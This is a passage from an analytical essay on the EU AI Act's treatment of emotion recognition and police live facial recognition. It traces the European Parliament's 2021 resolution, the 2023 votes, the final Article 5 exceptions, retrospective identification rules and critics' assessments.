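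Legislators justified the narrower ban by the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students. The European Commission adds that people in those positions are particularly vulnerable, and that data protection law and the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation can still apply elsewhere. García Majado finds this inconsistent, because if the software is unreliable, it is unreliable everywhere, and the imbalance of power is even greater in policing and migration. An asylum seeker cannot choose another border authority the way a job applicant can look for another employer. Governments could reply that courts supervise the police more closely than they supervise employers. This is true of arrests and searches, but less obviously true of a lie detector used only to choose whom an officer questions further.

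Day and colleagues similarly complain that the Act has no prohibition specific to AI in migration, despite evidence of discriminatory risk assessments and of emotion recognition used on asylum seekers.

### Workers and suspects under the same law

The ban on emotion recognition is fairly strict within its limits. The European Commission applies it to job applicants as well as employees, and to software that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing, though not from the words typed. It covers a system that infers that an employee is unhappy because she does not smile, but not one that only counts how often a newsreader smiles. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is outside the ban, although AlgorithmWatch lists tiredness among the states the ban covers.

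The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly too. An employer relying on the therapeutic exception needs a certified medical device, and software for detecting burnout or depression among staff does not qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer may detect dangerous stress in someone handling hazardous chemicals but may not look for signs of theft.

The same tools are legal when used on the public. A call centre may monitor its customers' anger but not its employees'. A supermarket may use cameras to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it keeps employees out of the analysis and has sufficient safeguards. By the same logic, a police force may use emotion recognition on the suspects it questions but not on its own officers.

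Article 5 would therefore not stop a border agency from reviving the iBorderCtrl interview, though the agency would have to meet the high-risk requirements once these apply. Such requirements are useful for a tool that works but sometimes makes mistakes. If Parliament was right in 2023 that faces and voices do not reliably reveal emotions, the officer overseeing the system would have no good way to tell which results to believe.

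## Live facial recognition and the police exceptions

In voting for Vitanov's resolution, MEPs called for something more limited than the permanent ban on facial recognition in public places that campaigners wanted. Press reports in October 2021 still described the resolution as a call for such a ban.

### What MEPs asked for in 2021

The permanent ban in paragraph 26 of the European Parliament's resolution applies only to "other human features", such as gait and voice. In paragraph 27, MEPs asked for a moratorium on facial recognition until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards, and there was empirical evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) Group also described the demand as a moratorium in a statement.

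The moratorium's scope is less clear. It covers systems with "the function of identification". In paragraph 25, MEPs used "identification" for comparing a photo with a database and "detection" for finding faces in live footage and matching them. Under those definitions, the moratorium would cover photo searches but not live surveillance. MEPs can hardly have intended to leave out live surveillance, since live cameras identify people too. But they clearly meant to halt searches with photos and recordings, which the AI Act regulates much more lightly than live recognition.

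Live cameras could also have fallen under the ban on biometric mass surveillance in paragraph 31. MEPs did not define mass surveillance, though in paragraph 6 they called it disproportionate by definition. A camera has to measure every passing face to find one suspect in a crowd, so paragraph 31 bans live recognition completely if everyone measured counts as being surveilled, but not if only the people the police are looking for do. MEPs also wanted all police use of biometric identification classed as high-risk, with additional requirements, which would make little sense if they had meant to ban all of it.

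### The vote of June 2023

Parliament's amendments to the AI Act went further than the resolution. They banned live identification in public places with no exceptions and no end date. They also banned "post" identification, which uses recordings, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). The EPP had obtained that exception in the committee negotiations. According to Agence Europe, it then surprised other groups by tabling amendments to allow some live identification as well. These would have let police use live identification to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant.

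Vitanov attacked these amendments in the plenary debate of 13 June, before most EPP speakers had defended them. The record of the debate, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), includes his story of a Pentagon test in which an AI system failed to detect any of eight soldiers. Some had somersaulted for 300 metres, and others had used cardboard boxes. Vitanov concluded that people who want to hide from such systems will always find a way while the innocent suffer, and added that a flawed technology is flawed no matter who uses it.

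Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member who spoke later, used the example of a missing child. He told MEPs that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours, and that the police therefore need every tool available. The figure shows how urgent such searches are, but it does not measure how often live facial recognition would find a child in time.

Vitanov's story does not answer Lenaers either. The soldiers were trying to fool a system that detected human beings rather than recognised particular faces, and a lost child is not trying to hide. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member in the Greens group, had a better objection. He said the exceptions were an illusion because courts are looking for thousands of people at any given time. If every wanted person justifies a search, the cameras may never be switched off. This is a serious problem for an exception that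 covers suspects, but much less so for one limited to missing children.

The votes the next day reflected some of that difference. MEPs kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). Benifei told reporters that the EPP's attempt had "completely failed". But the separate amendment on missing children lost more narrowly, by 300 votes to 268 with 48 abstentions, as AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that had campaigned for it, pointed out. It would have passed if 17 opponents had voted for it instead.

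### From a full ban to three exceptions

By November, Parliament was considering whether to trade the ban away. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that MEPs might accept limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. In the final law, Article 5(1)(h) allows the police to identify people live in public places where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

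- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

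Among the Act's exceptions, only the search for victims resembles the exception in paragraph 27 of the resolution. The ban also covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces comes under the GDPR instead.

The governments did not get everything they wanted. The table compares the trilogue text Henning published with the final law, including the offences in the European Commission's *Annex II*.

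| | Council, December 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Listed offences | 19 | 16 (without computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods) |
| Whom police may look for when investigating these offences | Any person | Suspects |
| Missing persons | Not listed | Listed |
| Who gives permission | A judicial authority | A judicial or independent administrative authority |
| Deadline for requesting permission in urgent cases | 48 hours | 24 hours |
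| Fundamental rights impact assessment in urgent cases | May follow later | Must come first |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk, with notice to regulators | High-risk, usually with permission |

Most of the changes restrict the police further, and Parliament probably secured them after it had given up the full ban. But the law is looser than the Council's text on missing persons and on who may give permission. It also lacks a paragraph that would have let the Commission open inquiries into how a country used live recognition. Under Article 5, the Commission only publishes annual reports based on national figures.

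### A robbery suspect at a station

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint. A camera films his face, and a witness tells the police that he plans to leave from the main railway station that afternoon. The police want to use live facial recognition on the station's cameras to find him.

Police can use live identification only if national law allows it. Article 5, as reproduced by RGPD, leaves each member state to decide whether to permit it, and for which purposes and offences. Where the law covers armed robbery, a case qualifies if the maximum sentence for the offence is at least four years. The police must also have completed an impact assessment and registered the system, although in urgent cases they may register it later.

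The police then ask a court or an independent authority for permission. The permission must be limited to what is strictly necessary, such as looking for one man at one station on one afternoon. If there is no time to ask first, they may switch the system on and apply for permission within 24 hours. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

The software measures the face of everyone who walks past. If 50,000 people walk past and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, officers receive five false alerts and at most one correct one. The Act prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on a match, so officers need something more than the match before they arrest anyone. The rule may not protect someone they stop and question by mistake, because a short identity check might not count as such a decision.

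If the court refuses permission afterwards, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. But Recital 35 exempts input lawfully acquired under other rules from deletion, so the station may be able to keep its ordinary CCTV recordings, and the police can ask to search those instead.

### Searching the recordings

The Future of Privacy Forum explains that police cannot turn live identification into "post", or after-the-fact, identification by adding a short artificial delay, because the Act counts processing "without significant delay" as real-time. The Act sets no fixed number of minutes. If detectives ran facial recognition on the station's footage the next day, however, the lighter rules in the European Commission's *Article 26* would apply.

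If the police do not yet know the robber's name, they may compare his picture with a police database without permission, because the Act exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect if it is based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Once they know who he is, they need permission to use facial recognition to trace him through the recordings. A court or an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review may give permission, and the police may apply up to 48 hours late.

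Article 26 has no list of offences and no minimum sentence, so the same rules apply to a search for someone suspected of stealing a bicycle. It prohibits untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a threat of an offence or a particular missing person. Parliament had wanted to limit retrospective identification to serious crime. The first reports of the December 2023 deal, which Henning summarised, still described a limit to people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but the final text requires only "a criminal offence".

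These rules do not apply yet. RGPD's *Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for such high-risk systems, after the postponement of July 2026. The law firm Cooley's guide, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but under the Act's transitional rules that date applies only to systems already on the market. Until the rules apply, searches of recordings depend on the Law Enforcement Directive and national law.

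### The national security exclusion

These conditions do not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security, military or defence purposes, which Article 2(3) excludes from the Act. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the organisation, so it can cover a police unit as well as an intelligence service. The final wording is more explicit than the Council's trilogue text, which also left national security to the member states.

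The word "exclusively" sets a limit, so if the police use the same cameras to look for robbers, the Act applies to that use. Terrorism is harder to classify, because preventing an attack is a police purpose under Article 5 and also a common task of intelligence services. A government could therefore try to avoid the Act's conditions by calling an operation a matter of national security.

MEPs said little about this in the 2021 resolution, which dealt with police and criminal courts, though they mentioned intelligence services in the paragraph on private face databases.

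### Vitanov's verdict and his critics

The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its announcement. In the S&D Group's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, issued the same day, Vitanov mentioned "immense pressure" from industry, lobbyists and certain member states. He said the Socialists should be proud "that we managed to safeguard people's fundamental rights".

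Neither Vitanov nor Benifei mentioned facial recognition in that statement. Benifei said the group had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions". If he meant the text of the law, that is wrong, because Parliament had given up the full ban on live identification, among other things. He also said AI would not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime, but the Act bans such predictions only in part.

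Vitanov's claim is vaguer, and whether it holds depends on what the final law is compared with. The Commission's 2021 draft would have allowed live searches for suspects of any of the 32 types of offence in the European arrest warrant law, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. The final law covers half as many offences and sets a higher sentence threshold, so it allows the police less than the Commission proposed, though much more than Parliament's position of June 2023 would have.

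Amnesty International (2023) had ruled out any compromise before the trilogues began, saying there was "no human rights compliant way" to use remote biometric identification. The law fails by that standard, however strict its conditions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, acknowledged in its response to the December deal, *EU AI Act* (2023), that some protections had been won, but concluded that the Act had not put people and their rights first. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch made a similar assessment to Henning, saying the deal contained far more bans than the Commission's draft but also a number of loopholes.

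Legal scholars on Verfassungsblog criticised the exceptions as vague and the safeguards as insufficient. The charge of vagueness is most convincing for terrorism, since a government could argue that an attack is always foreseeable. The list of offences is more precise, though "environmental crime" and "sabotage" could cover some forms of protest if national law punishes them severely enough. The scholars also complained that the rules are not harmonised. Each country decides whether to use the exceptions, so police may lawfully scan a traveller's face on one side of a border but not on the other.

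### Does the Act restrict live recognition or legitimise it?

Police need a national law to use live facial recognition, because Article 5 does not itself give them that power. The national law may be stricter than the Act but not looser. The Act restricts countries that already used the technology without such rules.

The critics' concern is more plausible where a government has yet to introduce live facial recognition. Ministers there can now present a bill as compliant by citing the list of purposes that the EU accepts, whereas under Parliament's version they could not have proposed one. They might still have proposed one if there had been no Act. Clare Daly, an Irish left-wing MEP, complained in the June 2023 debate that her government was already moving legislation on facial recognition before a possible EU ban.

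Decisions under the new rules have been slow to appear. Dostupný advokát's *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, an article on a Czech legal website, describes what it calls the first decision on biometric identification to rely on recital 35. The authority considered whether the place was publicly accessible as well as whether the technology worked. Supporters of the Act hoped for this kind of review, but one case is too few to tell how often authorities will refuse the police.

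In March 2025, a month after Article 5 began to apply, Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and fine people who attended them anyway, and allowed the police to identify participants with facial recognition. Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence and does not carry a four-year sentence, so Article 5 would not allow the police to identify marchers live on that ground. If the police film the march and search the recordings later, Article 5 does not apply. From December 2027, Article 26 will require such searches to be linked to a criminal offence, but it is unclear whether an infringement punished only by a fine would count.
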